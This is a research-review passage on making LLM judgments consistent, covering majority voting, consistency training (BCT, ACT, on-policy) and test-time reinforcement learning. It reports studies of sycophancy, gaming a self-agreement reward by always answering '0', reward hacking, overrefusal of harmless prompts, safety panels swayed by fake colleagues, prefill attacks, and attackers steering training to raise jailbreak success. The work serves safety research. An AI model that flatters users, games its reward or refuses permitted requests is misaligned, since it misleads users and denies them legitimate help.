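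Mixing also fails if all the models receive the same misleading message. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six open models from five families judge whether content was unsafe, using six data sets that included everyday moral judgments. The panel flagged an item if at least four models did. Each model judged every item alone, then again after reading a message in which six imaginary colleagues either abstained or gave the wrong verdict. The table shows how often harmless items were flagged. The last column is Hu and Qu's estimate of the panel rate if the models' errors were independent.

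| What the models read | Average model | Panel | Panel, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Colleagues abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Colleagues say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

When the colleagues wrongly called harmless items unsafe, the panel flagged all of those items, including a question about how to gut a fish. Using models from five families did not prevent this. Even without any message from colleagues, the panel raised two and a half times as many false alarms as it would have if the models' errors were independent, because the models tended to misjudge the same items.

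Most of the errors were harmless items judged unsafe. When the colleagues disagreed with them, models switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75% of the time but from "unsafe" to "safe" only 17% of the time, so misses on harmful items hardly increased. Most of the models were small and a few years old. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini changed 78% to 95% of its correct verdicts on harmless items, while GPT-4.1-mini changed only 8% to 20%, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

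Letting models discuss a question before voting adds another shared influence on their votes. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) finds that debate can amplify the participating models' biases, and suggests using different kinds of models as one remedy. Hu and Qu's results suggest using different models may not be enough if they all respond to the same message in the same way.

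Mixing models has another drawback when the aim is to stabilise one model's values. If two other models outvote it, the user gets the panel's values, which may be better than the original model's but are not a more consistent version of them.

### Removing the cue

The other remedy is to remove whatever pushes all the answers in the same direction. Hu and Qu's table supports this: the same panel flagged 21.6% of harmless items without the misleading message and 100% with it. Warning a model about the influence was less effective. When Hu and Qu told Qwen2.5-7B to think independently after it had read the message, it returned to its original verdict in 44% of the cases where it had switched.

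Removing a cue from a user's message is harder, because the program has to separate pressure from information. It can safely delete "please tell me I'm right", but "my sister thinks I was cruel" may be a fact about the dispute. Turning statements into questions may be a gentler option. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when users ask questions instead of making assertions. Unlike ordinary paraphrasing, this rewording is designed to change the feature that causes the shift.

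Huang and colleagues tested a neutral prompt with an added instruction to judge independently. The instruction lowered agreement with the unsupported statements by 19.6 points, but it lowered the share of verdicts clearing a blamed Reddit author by only 4.2 points. They did not combine it with a plea for reassurance, so its effect under that pressure is unknown.

Even removing every cue leaves the bias that a model shows without one. On the neutral versions, Qwen3-14B cleared 42% of the authors whom the forum had blamed. Some of those verdicts may be defensible, but no edit to the user's message will fix any that are wrong.

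Sometimes the bias comes from the options the program offers. Havinga asked the models to guess a child's gender from a phrase that gave no clue. One model, clef-flash, gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named a boy or a girl. A vote between "girl" and "boy" would have made an arbitrary lean look like a firm belief. When Havinga added "can't tell" as an option, clef-flash chose it every time, as did three of the other five models. This removed the problem without more samples or a different model.

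### Counting the questions where the usual answer is wrong

Before using a vote, a developer can extend the earlier check on refusals to other value questions. The developer collects realistic questions, has several people label them independently, and sets aside those on which the labellers disagree. The developer then runs each remaining question many times, with the same perturbations as the planned system, and counts the questions whose most common answer is wrong.

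The table shows a made-up result for 200 questions with 21 runs each. The last two columns give the expected number of wrong answers if each question is asked once.

| Right answers out of 21 | Questions | Average chance of a right answer | Wrong answers, single run | Wrong answers, vote over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 21 | 150 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 11 to 19 | 30 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 to 10 | 12 | 0.30 | 8.4 | 12 |
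| 0 or 1 | 8 | 0.01 | 7.9 | 8 |
| All | 200 | | 25.3 | 20 |

Voting lowers the total number of wrong answers from about 25 to 20, so it improves the overall score. But the system now gives the wrong answer to 20 questions nearly every time. Voting noticeably raises the error rate on the 12 in the third row, and the developer could send questions with such split votes to a person. That would miss the 8 in the fourth row, where the runs almost all agree, so the developer would need the labels to find those.

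The sample size limits how precisely the check can estimate the rate of wrong modal answers. If none of 200 randomly chosen questions has a wrong modal answer, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. If 12 do, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 10%. These limits apply to each topic or language separately, so each needs its own sample.

The test should also include realistic pressure. Each question can appear in a neutral version and in versions where the user asks for reassurance, claims that others agree or cites an authority. If the modal answer is right in the neutral version but wrong in another, the developer has found a cue that voting will amplify. Hu and Qu recommend the same approach for panels, testing each model alone and then with the messages it will receive in use.

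When the model consistently disagrees with a label, someone should review the label without knowing which answer the model gave. The Colombian test had several rounds of expert review and still contained a faulty question. Labellers who follow the same guidelines as the people who rated the model's answers during training may approve the same mistakes, and the check will then detect only the model's departures from its training objective. Finding errors in the objective itself requires some labels from people who had no part in setting it.

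## Can training for consistency do the same job?

Voting requires running the model many times for every query, and it can't correct an answer the model gets wrong on most runs. Consistency training changes the model itself, so each query then needs only one run. A developer takes a prompt the model handles well, adds something that ought to make no difference, such as flattery or a jailbreak, and trains the model to answer the altered prompt the same way it answers the original.

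### Copying a clean prompt or copying the majority

In the request about a partner's messages, suppose the developer picks the first wording, which the model refuses 95% of the time, as the clean prompt. If training works perfectly, the model will refuse all five wordings 95% of the time, including the fifth, which it used to refuse only 20% of the time. If the developer picks the fifth wording instead, the same training will teach the model to answer all five 80% of the time. A large vote across the original five wordings leads to a refusal whichever wording the developer prefers, because the vote follows the most common answer.

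Training can therefore fix some errors that voting reinforces, such as giving in to a user's plea for reassurance. The developer can remove the plea from the prompt, record the model's answer, and train the model to give that answer when the plea is included.

Even perfect consistency training leaves the variation that comes from sampling. Once the model refuses each of the five wordings 95% of the time, the expected squared error for a random wording falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Nearly all of that 0.05 is variance (0.0475), which averaging could still reduce.

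Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe consistency training in a general form. The developer maximises

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

Here L measures how well a model with weights θ does on individual examples, and λ sets the weight on consistency. The function φ scores a group of prompts x and answers y together, for example 0 if the answers fit and −1 if they don't. The first term rules out the trivial solution of answering everything the same way. The function φ can also require answers to differ, for example that a model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. A vote on either question alone can't enforce that.

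### Matching outputs and matching internal states

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, works on the model's output. The untrained model answers the clean prompt, and the developer trains it to produce the same response, y, to the altered prompt. The loss is

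−Σ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier tokens of y), summed over the tokens yₜ

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state and ignores the response. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, called its activations. The loss is the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. A preliminary test suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the clean prompt's activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the altered prompt, it avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user 86% of the time, up from 49%.

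For sycophancy, the altered prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong option. For jailbreaks, they were disguised versions of harmful requests, and the researchers kept only those that the model answered despite refusing the plain request. They trained a separate copy of each model for each problem. In the table, ClearHarm is a set of harmful requests, and the last two columns show results on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

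| Model | Training | Avoids user's wrong answer | Attack success, ClearHarm | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BCT | 79.5% | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ACT | 80.1% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
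| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |

The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy, but BCT stopped far more jailbreaks. It also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, up from 2%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would fix this, but they didn't test it. Smoothing defences can also make a model refuse harmless requests, but an operator can turn smoothing off for a single query.

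Using the model's own answers as targets has an advantage when the aim is to preserve its values. In the sycophancy experiment, the researchers also trained Gemini on older responses from GPT-3.5. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after BCT on its own answers. A model's own answers also reflect its developer's current guidelines, while another model's may not.

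### When the clean answer is already wrong

Irpan and colleagues warn that the same procedure could make a model consistently unsafe, so they kept only clean prompts that the model handled safely. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already misbehaved. They first gave open models with 7 to 20 billion weights a specific fault by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small data set).

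Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. ACT increased it by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by 10.0 points on average but reduced it in 7 of 20 runs, so the direction of its effect is less certain. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in how a task is scored, fell by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT.

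Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and strengthens ones that persist across prompts. They explain the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results by noting that their own sycophantic models often misbehaved on the clean prompts too. However, the clean prompt in their example only asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The risk of strengthening faults is smaller for models with ordinary alignment training. Across their methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

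Training can also affect behaviour that it doesn't target. On a separate test of harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the models' average harmfulness rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who trains a model to resist flattery should therefore retest whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT shows the model good responses but doesn't correct the bad ones it would have written. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train on the model's own attempts instead. The model being trained, called the student, answers the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original, called the teacher, sees the clean prompt and scores each token of the student's answer:

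δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | altered prompt, earlier tokens) − log p_teacher(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student begins its answer to a jailbreak with "Sure", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.6 while the teacher gives it 0.05. Then δ is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, and training makes that opening less likely. As the student improves, the teacher scores the student's new attempts.

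On multiple-choice questions where the user pushed a wrong answer, three open models chose that answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. In one example, a user cited "a leading expert" in support of a wrong answer about lung cancer risk. Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after on-policy training, whereas after BCT it worked out the right answer but then deferred to the expert.

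The researchers also trained an attacking model against each defended model. On two small Qwen models, the attacker succeeded on about 12% and 4% of harmful requests after BCT, and 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper's abstract reports an average defence rate of 87% for BCT, while its results section implies 95%.

BCT also damaged other abilities more than on-policy training did. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the version trained on-policy kept much of its ability. But BCT used a learning rate ten times higher and made nine passes through the data instead of five, so these settings may explain part of the difference.

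The teacher's prompt can also contain information that the student's lacks. In one experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as the danger of giving whole cherry tomatoes to a toddler, while the student's contained only a parent's request for a recipe. After training, models mentioned such hazards unprompted, including in subject areas outside the training data. A vote over a model's answers can't add the warning if most of those answers omit it.

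On-policy training takes more computation than BCT, but it can still be cheap compared with voting. Han and colleagues spent about $50 on sycophancy training for three models, or $17 each. If a model call costs a tenth of a cent, a vote over 11 runs adds one cent per query, so voting becomes more expensive than training after about 1,700 queries. This comparison leaves out the cost of designing the training pairs and testing the result, and a developer has to repeat the training for each new model.

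### Where to apply the training

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and then a component called the MLP processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method for each. One trains the model to distribute its attention the same way for the clean and altered prompts. The other trains it to keep the MLP's activations pointing in the same direction for both prompts.

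They measured how much a user's suggestion raised the chance of choosing a wrong answer. On held-out questions, attention training reduced this effect to 1.9% of its original size, averaged over five models, and MLP training reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. In a separate experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, attention training removed 99% of the effect on MMLU questions, but the model still gave sycophantic answers on 76.6% of a test from Anthropic. Resistance to one form of sycophancy may therefore not extend to others.

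Developers can't usefully use the internal methods to train a model on examples of prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are the same with or without those words, which leaves no difference to train away. BCT trains the model on the response instead, and it eliminated the attack's effect in the researchers' tests.

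The next table shows how training Gemma 3 27B against one problem affected others. Lower numbers are better. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model. Frustration is a judge's score from 0 to 10 for signs of distress when a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. The prefill column shows how much the prefill attack increases harmful compliance.

| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
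|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLP training against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT against frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

MLP training against sycophancy reduced the prefill effect from 52 to 34 points, so an internal method can help against prefill attacks even when the training targets a different problem. But training the model to stay calm under rejection raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce jailbreaks, although Irpan and colleagues had cut them from 76% to 11% in the same model. The jailbreak rates before training differ, so the two groups probably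 used different attack prompts, but the conflict shows that BCT's success depends heavily on the details.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much. When Gautam and colleagues put biographical facts about a historical figure before a question, the untrained model often answered as that person. After BCT with facts about Hitler, the model stopped doing this for all 44 figures they tested, including Gandhi and Shakespeare. This was the intended result, but a model that learns to ignore context in a moral dilemma might disregard a fact that matters. The developer chooses the training pairs and so decides what the model should ignore, much as the designer of a vote does by choosing perturbations.

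### More consistent verdicts, but no better

A model can also become more consistent as a by-product of other training. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study, tried to improve the moral judgment of a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by rewarding good arguments. The model wrote eight arguments about each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, arguing from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the winners were rewarded. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The training did not reward the model for giving the same verdict on a dilemma twice.

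| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy (siding with whichever party tells the story) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, but its judgments didn't improve. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may take the easiest premise, the one in the user's message. The study used one small model with a single run per setting, so the smaller changes may not recur. The researchers also didn't try training aimed directly at moral sycophancy, so the study doesn't show that such training would fail.

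Putting four carefully chosen worked examples in the prompt, with no training, reduced order-related changes even further, to 2.1%. It also lowered moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. With arbitrary examples, order-related changes fell to 4.3%, but sycophancy stayed high at 48.8%. Stability under reordering is therefore easy to obtain and is weak evidence of sound judgment.

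### Training before voting

If voting amplifies a model's usual answer, a developer should correct that answer before taking a vote. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested combinations of these two steps on a task with exact answers. Three open models checked worked solutions to equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5, judging whether the final answer was right and whether every step was valid, and identifying the first invalid step. The untrained models rejected 76% to 85% of the valid solutions that took an unusual route, such as doubling both sides first.

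The table shows accuracy on the unusual solutions for one answer and for a vote over seven. Fine-tuning used 27,000 labelled solutions.

| Model | Final answer: one, vote | Steps valid: one, vote | First invalid step: one, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, untrained | 76.3%, 32.0% | 54.1%, 31.1% | 24.1%, 35.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, fine-tuned | 73.3%, 63.9% | 69.4%, 47.6% | 42.9%, 43.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 71.7%, 34.4% | 52.7%, 53.6% | 14.4%, 30.1% |
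| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 76.5%, 78.2% | 77.9%, 84.5% | 44.9%, 81.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, fine-tuned | 67.1%, 66.7% | 61.0%, 33.3% | 33.7%, 33.3% |

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting helps when errors are noisy and hurts when they are systematic. Qwen's results fit this well, since voting raised all three of its scores after fine-tuning. Voting mostly hurt the fine-tuned GPT-OSS. Fine-tuning made Phi-4 accept too many flawed solutions, and with voting it accepted every one. Training before voting helps only if the training makes the model's most common answer correct.

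The large losses in the untrained models probably have another cause as well. Voting entrenches a mistake that the model makes on most runs, but GPT-OSS's single answers about the final result were right three times in four. Those single answers came from greedy decoding, while the votes used samples at a temperature of 0.3, so the comparison changes two things. The voted answers also seem to contradict each other. On valid but unusual solutions, the GPT-OSS vote correctly reported no invalid step 96% of the time but correctly called the steps valid only 19% of the time. The program took a separate vote on each question, which can produce such contradictions, as in the earlier phone example, but contradictions this frequent may also come from a problem in reading the replies.

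A model that rejects a valid solution because it looks unfamiliar is making a mistake similar to refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. In both cases the model relies on surface form, and rerunning it doesn't change that. But the researchers knew which answers training should reinforce because an exact checker labelled every equation, and no such checker exists for advice about a family quarrel. The study is therefore better evidence for the order of the two steps than for any expected gain for values.

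### Combining the two

In the earlier made-up case, a model wrongly sides with a user in 40% of runs when the message is neutral and in 55% when the user pleads for reassurance. The table shows how often each method produces an answer that sides with a pleading user.

| Method | Wrongly sides with a pleading user |
|---|---|
| Single run | 55% |
| Vote over 101 runs | 84% |
| Consistency training, single run | 40% |
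| Consistency training, then a vote over 101 runs | 2% |

Perfect consistency training lowers the error rate to 40%, the same as in neutral runs. Most runs then give the right answer, so a vote can remove almost all of the remaining error. Neither method does this alone. If the model were wrong in 60% of neutral runs, the same training would leave it wrong most of the time, and a vote would raise the error rate to 98%. The developer would then need training that corrects the neutral answer.

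How much voting helps also depends on how much the model's answers still vary. Newer models already vary less on clear-cut requests, so after successful consistency training a developer might run a vote only on queries where a few samples disagree with each other.

Repeated runs can also help during training. If a model refuses a clean prompt 80% of the time, about one in five sampled training targets will be a harmful answer, and BCT will teach the model to copy those answers. The developer can sample each clean prompt several times and train only on a response that matches the majority, as long as the majority is right.

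## What happens when a model is trained on its own majority vote?

A majority vote can also supply the training targets without a clean prompt or an outside check on the answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this with the queries a model receives in use. This training changes the model's weights, so turning off the vote no longer restores the original model.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method for mathematics problems without known answers. Each round has four steps:

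1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. The program gives a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded responses more likely. To save computation, it uses only 32 of the 64.

The updated model then votes again in the next round. On the 2024 AIME contest, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

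Training can make a model's single answers more accurate than its original majority vote. On AMC, a set of problems from another American contest, a smaller model's single answers ended up over 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the votes improving as the model does. Some of the gain may also come from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. On the easiest problems in one test set, the same model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072.

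Training can also help when the vote is wrong. Early in the AIME run, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It can't happen when the only options are refusing and answering, because if the vote picks the wrong one, every response gets the wrong reward.

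### From 60:40 to certainty

Suppose a model answers a harmful request in 60% of runs and refuses in 40%. The vote favours answering, so training rewards the answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the largest change that one round can make. If p is the probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

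Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the model as it was at the start of the round. With β = 1, e^(1/β) is 2.718, and the first round gives

p′ = (0.6 × 2.718) / (0.6 × 2.718 + 0.4) = 0.80

Each further round multiplies the odds of answering by 2.718, so the probability rises to 0.92, 0.97 and 0.99. After four rounds, refusals have fallen from two runs in five to about one in a hundred. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, so it takes more rounds. A majority vote over many runs would also suppress these refusals, but only while a program was counting the votes, whereas the trained model rarely refuses even in a single run.

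He and colleagues prove that the model converges on its initial majority answer if that answer wins every vote and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion, which applies whether or not the answer is right. But its proof shows only that the answer's probability, p, keeps rising, and p could level off below 1. With two possible answers the conclusion does hold, because the push towards the majority answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

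The model's accuracy tends to rise and then fall. When He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a large set of mathematics problems, its accuracy at first kept pace with that of a copy trained on the true answers, then dropped as its responses agreed with each other more and more. Even the most stable settings only delayed the drop to about 1,000 updates. The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence instead of agreement. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. On the other three, the model's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

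### Mixing harmful requests into the training

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how this training affects refusals. They trained five models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on AMC math problems, with 64 votes per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the original model. Another model judged whether responses to three sets of jailbreak prompts were harmful.

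Training on mathematics alone barely affected safety. The attack success rate changed by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak set. The exception was Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

The researchers then mixed jailbreak prompts with the mathematics problems, about three for every five, and measured attack success on other prompts from the same set. The last set, Llama Artifacts, contains attacks tuned against Llama-8B.

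| Model | JailbreakV-28k, before and after | WildJailbreak, before and after | Llama Artifacts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27%, 5% | 41%, 3% | 74%, 0% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22%, 10% | 36%, 2% | 82%, 94% |
| Llama-1B | 9%, 2% | 6%, 1% | 18%, 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5%, 1% | 35%, 16% | 8%, 0% |
| Llama-8B | 1%, 1% | 3%, 0% | 90%, 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whatever behaviour is dominant: refusals if the model mostly refuses, harmful answers if it mostly complies. Qwen-1.5B fits this well, since its attack success rate fell from 36% to 2% on one set and rose from 82% to 94% on another. (The paper also gives 76% and 78% as starting values for the second set, so the size of the rise is uncertain.)

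The rest of the table supports only half of the conclusion. In the 12 combinations where the model initially complied less than half the time, attack success fell in 11 and stayed at 1% in the other. In the three where it initially complied more than half the time, attack success rose in one, hardly moved in another, and fell from 74% to zero in the third. A simpler rule, that this training makes refusals more common whatever the model did before, fits 13 of the 15 results.

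Even some of the falls in compliance that fit the conclusion look too large. Qwen-0.5B fell from 41% to 3%, but a model that complies 41% of the time overall probably complies more often than not on a fair number of individual prompts. If training strengthened the usual behaviour on each prompt, the model would keep complying on those prompts and its final rate would be well above 3%, unless what it learned from the other prompts outweighed this.

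### A plurality of strings against a majority of behaviours

The most likely explanation is how the program counts votes. TTRL was designed for problems with a short final answer, and in this study the program used the last token of each response as its label. Khattar and colleagues point out that refusals tend to end in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry", while harmful answers end in many different ways. They use this to explain why refusals were amplified more than harmful answers. It can also explain how refusals could win the vote when most responses were harmful.

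Suppose Qwen-0.5B writes 64 responses to a jailbreak prompt, of which 17 are refusals and 47 are harmful. Twelve of the refusals end with the same token, and no more than six of the harmful answers share an ending. (The split matches the model's 74% attack success rate, but the endings are made up.) The refusal ending wins with 12 votes. Those 12 responses get a reward, and the other 52, including five refusals, get nothing. The update makes refusals more common, so they win the next vote by a larger margin. The model converges on the most common ending, which belongs to a refusal, even though it complied in most of its original responses.

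If this is right, a program that first sorted responses into "refused" and "answered" would have pushed the same model towards complying every time. The improvement in safety would then be an accident of how the text was processed, and relying on it would be unwise. But this doesn't explain why Qwen-1.5B, which started only eight points higher on the same attacks, moved in the opposite direction.

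Khattar and colleagues also tried a program that gave a response an empty label if it contained no number. In some preliminary runs this strengthened the shift towards refusal, perhaps because harmful instructions often contain numbers and refusals rarely do. The effect wasn't consistent across models and attacks, and they leave a fuller test to future work.

### The cost to mathematics

Adding jailbreak prompts reduced what the models learned about mathematics in all 15 combinations, by 1.5 to 14 percentage points compared with training on mathematics alone. The table's last column gives the range over the three jailbreak sets.

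| Model | AMC accuracy before training | After mathematics alone | After mathematics and jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% to 13.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3% to 36.0% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2% to 6.1% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% to 21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0% to 9.0% |

The Qwen models still finished above their starting points, but the Llama models mostly finished below theirs. The researchers ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added prompts. With their mix of prompts, matching the original amount of mathematics would have taken 400 steps, so the models were trained on about an eighth less of it. That may explain part of the smaller gains, but it doesn't explain why a model would end up worse than it began.

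Judging by the training logs, a more direct cause seems to be that the Llama models began to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem. Llama-1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0," even when the answer wasn't 0. Zhang and colleagues had warned of this shortcut, because a model that answers "0" to every problem always agrees with itself and so always gets the full reward.

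Mathematical accuracy also fell when harmful behaviour increased. Qwen-1.5B reached 36.0% after training with the Llama Artifacts prompts, compared with 37.7% without them. Making a model safer therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

### Ordinary prompts can weaken refusals

Khattar and colleagues also replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 harmless requests from UltraFeedback, a collection of instruction-following prompts. The attack success rate on JailbreakV-28k then rose in all five models, from 27% to 38% and 22% to 25% in the two Qwen models, and from 9% to 22%, 4% to 20% and 1% to 3% in the three Llama models. Mathematical accuracy was again lower than after training on mathematics alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

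The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more willing to follow harmful ones. This happened without any attack. If a developer ran TTRL on live traffic, the model could become more or less likely to refuse depending on what people happened to ask it that week. An attacker could also steer the process. When the researchers trained Llama-8B on prompts designed to do this, attack success on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%. When they built such prompts from a different jailbreak set, the rise was small and disappeared by the end of training.

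The models were small and were trained for a few hundred steps on a few dozen added prompts. The percentages may not carry over to larger models, but the results show that training on unlabelled queries can change how a model responds to a quite different kind of request.

### When the vote gives the wrong label

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which a vote can mislabel a question. The model's modal answer may be wrong, or the modal answer may be right but lose the vote by chance. For questions with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the modal answer. The probability of a wrong label is then

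U = B + (1 − 2B)V

More votes reduce V but don't change B, so they correct only errors due to chance. Wang and colleagues add that one generally can't tell from a model's own votes alone that its most common answer is wrong.

Bad luck does more harm in training than in a single vote, because each result influences the next. With eight samples and a 60:40 split, the less common answer wins the first vote about 29% of the time if ties are broken at random. When it does, the update narrows the gap between the two answers, which makes the less common one more likely to win again.

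Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up ends up winning. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable score, and two answers are close at the start, the probability is approximately

1 − Φ( g / (s√η) )

Here g is the initial gap between the two scores, η is the size of each update, s measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one simulated example with ten possible answers and eight samples per round, the runner-up won 30% of the time. By the formula, making the updates a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. The assumption by He and colleagues that the initial majority keeps winning is therefore safest with many votes and small updates.

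In a real network the answers share weights, so an update to the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and used them to predict which answer three language models would settle on for multiple-choice questions. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They also continued training on 1,792 questions where one answer had reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer overtook it.

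Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same thing happen to correct answers. They followed individual mathematics problems through training in three models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% got worse. On the problems in one test set that Llama-3.2-3B eventually got wrong, the correct answer received 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. Problems that got worse rarely recovered.

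The damage depends heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of the problems in that test set, but Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of them reliably, got worse on only 0.8%. Llama's average accuracy did not reveal the damage. It rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because the gains on problems Llama could already solve outweighed the losses.

A falling flip rate was an early warning. Lin and colleagues define it here as the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. The correct answer still made up 41.1% of Llama's responses on the same test set while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% after the flip rate collapsed. So a low flip rate doesn't show that training has gone well.

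### Safeguards

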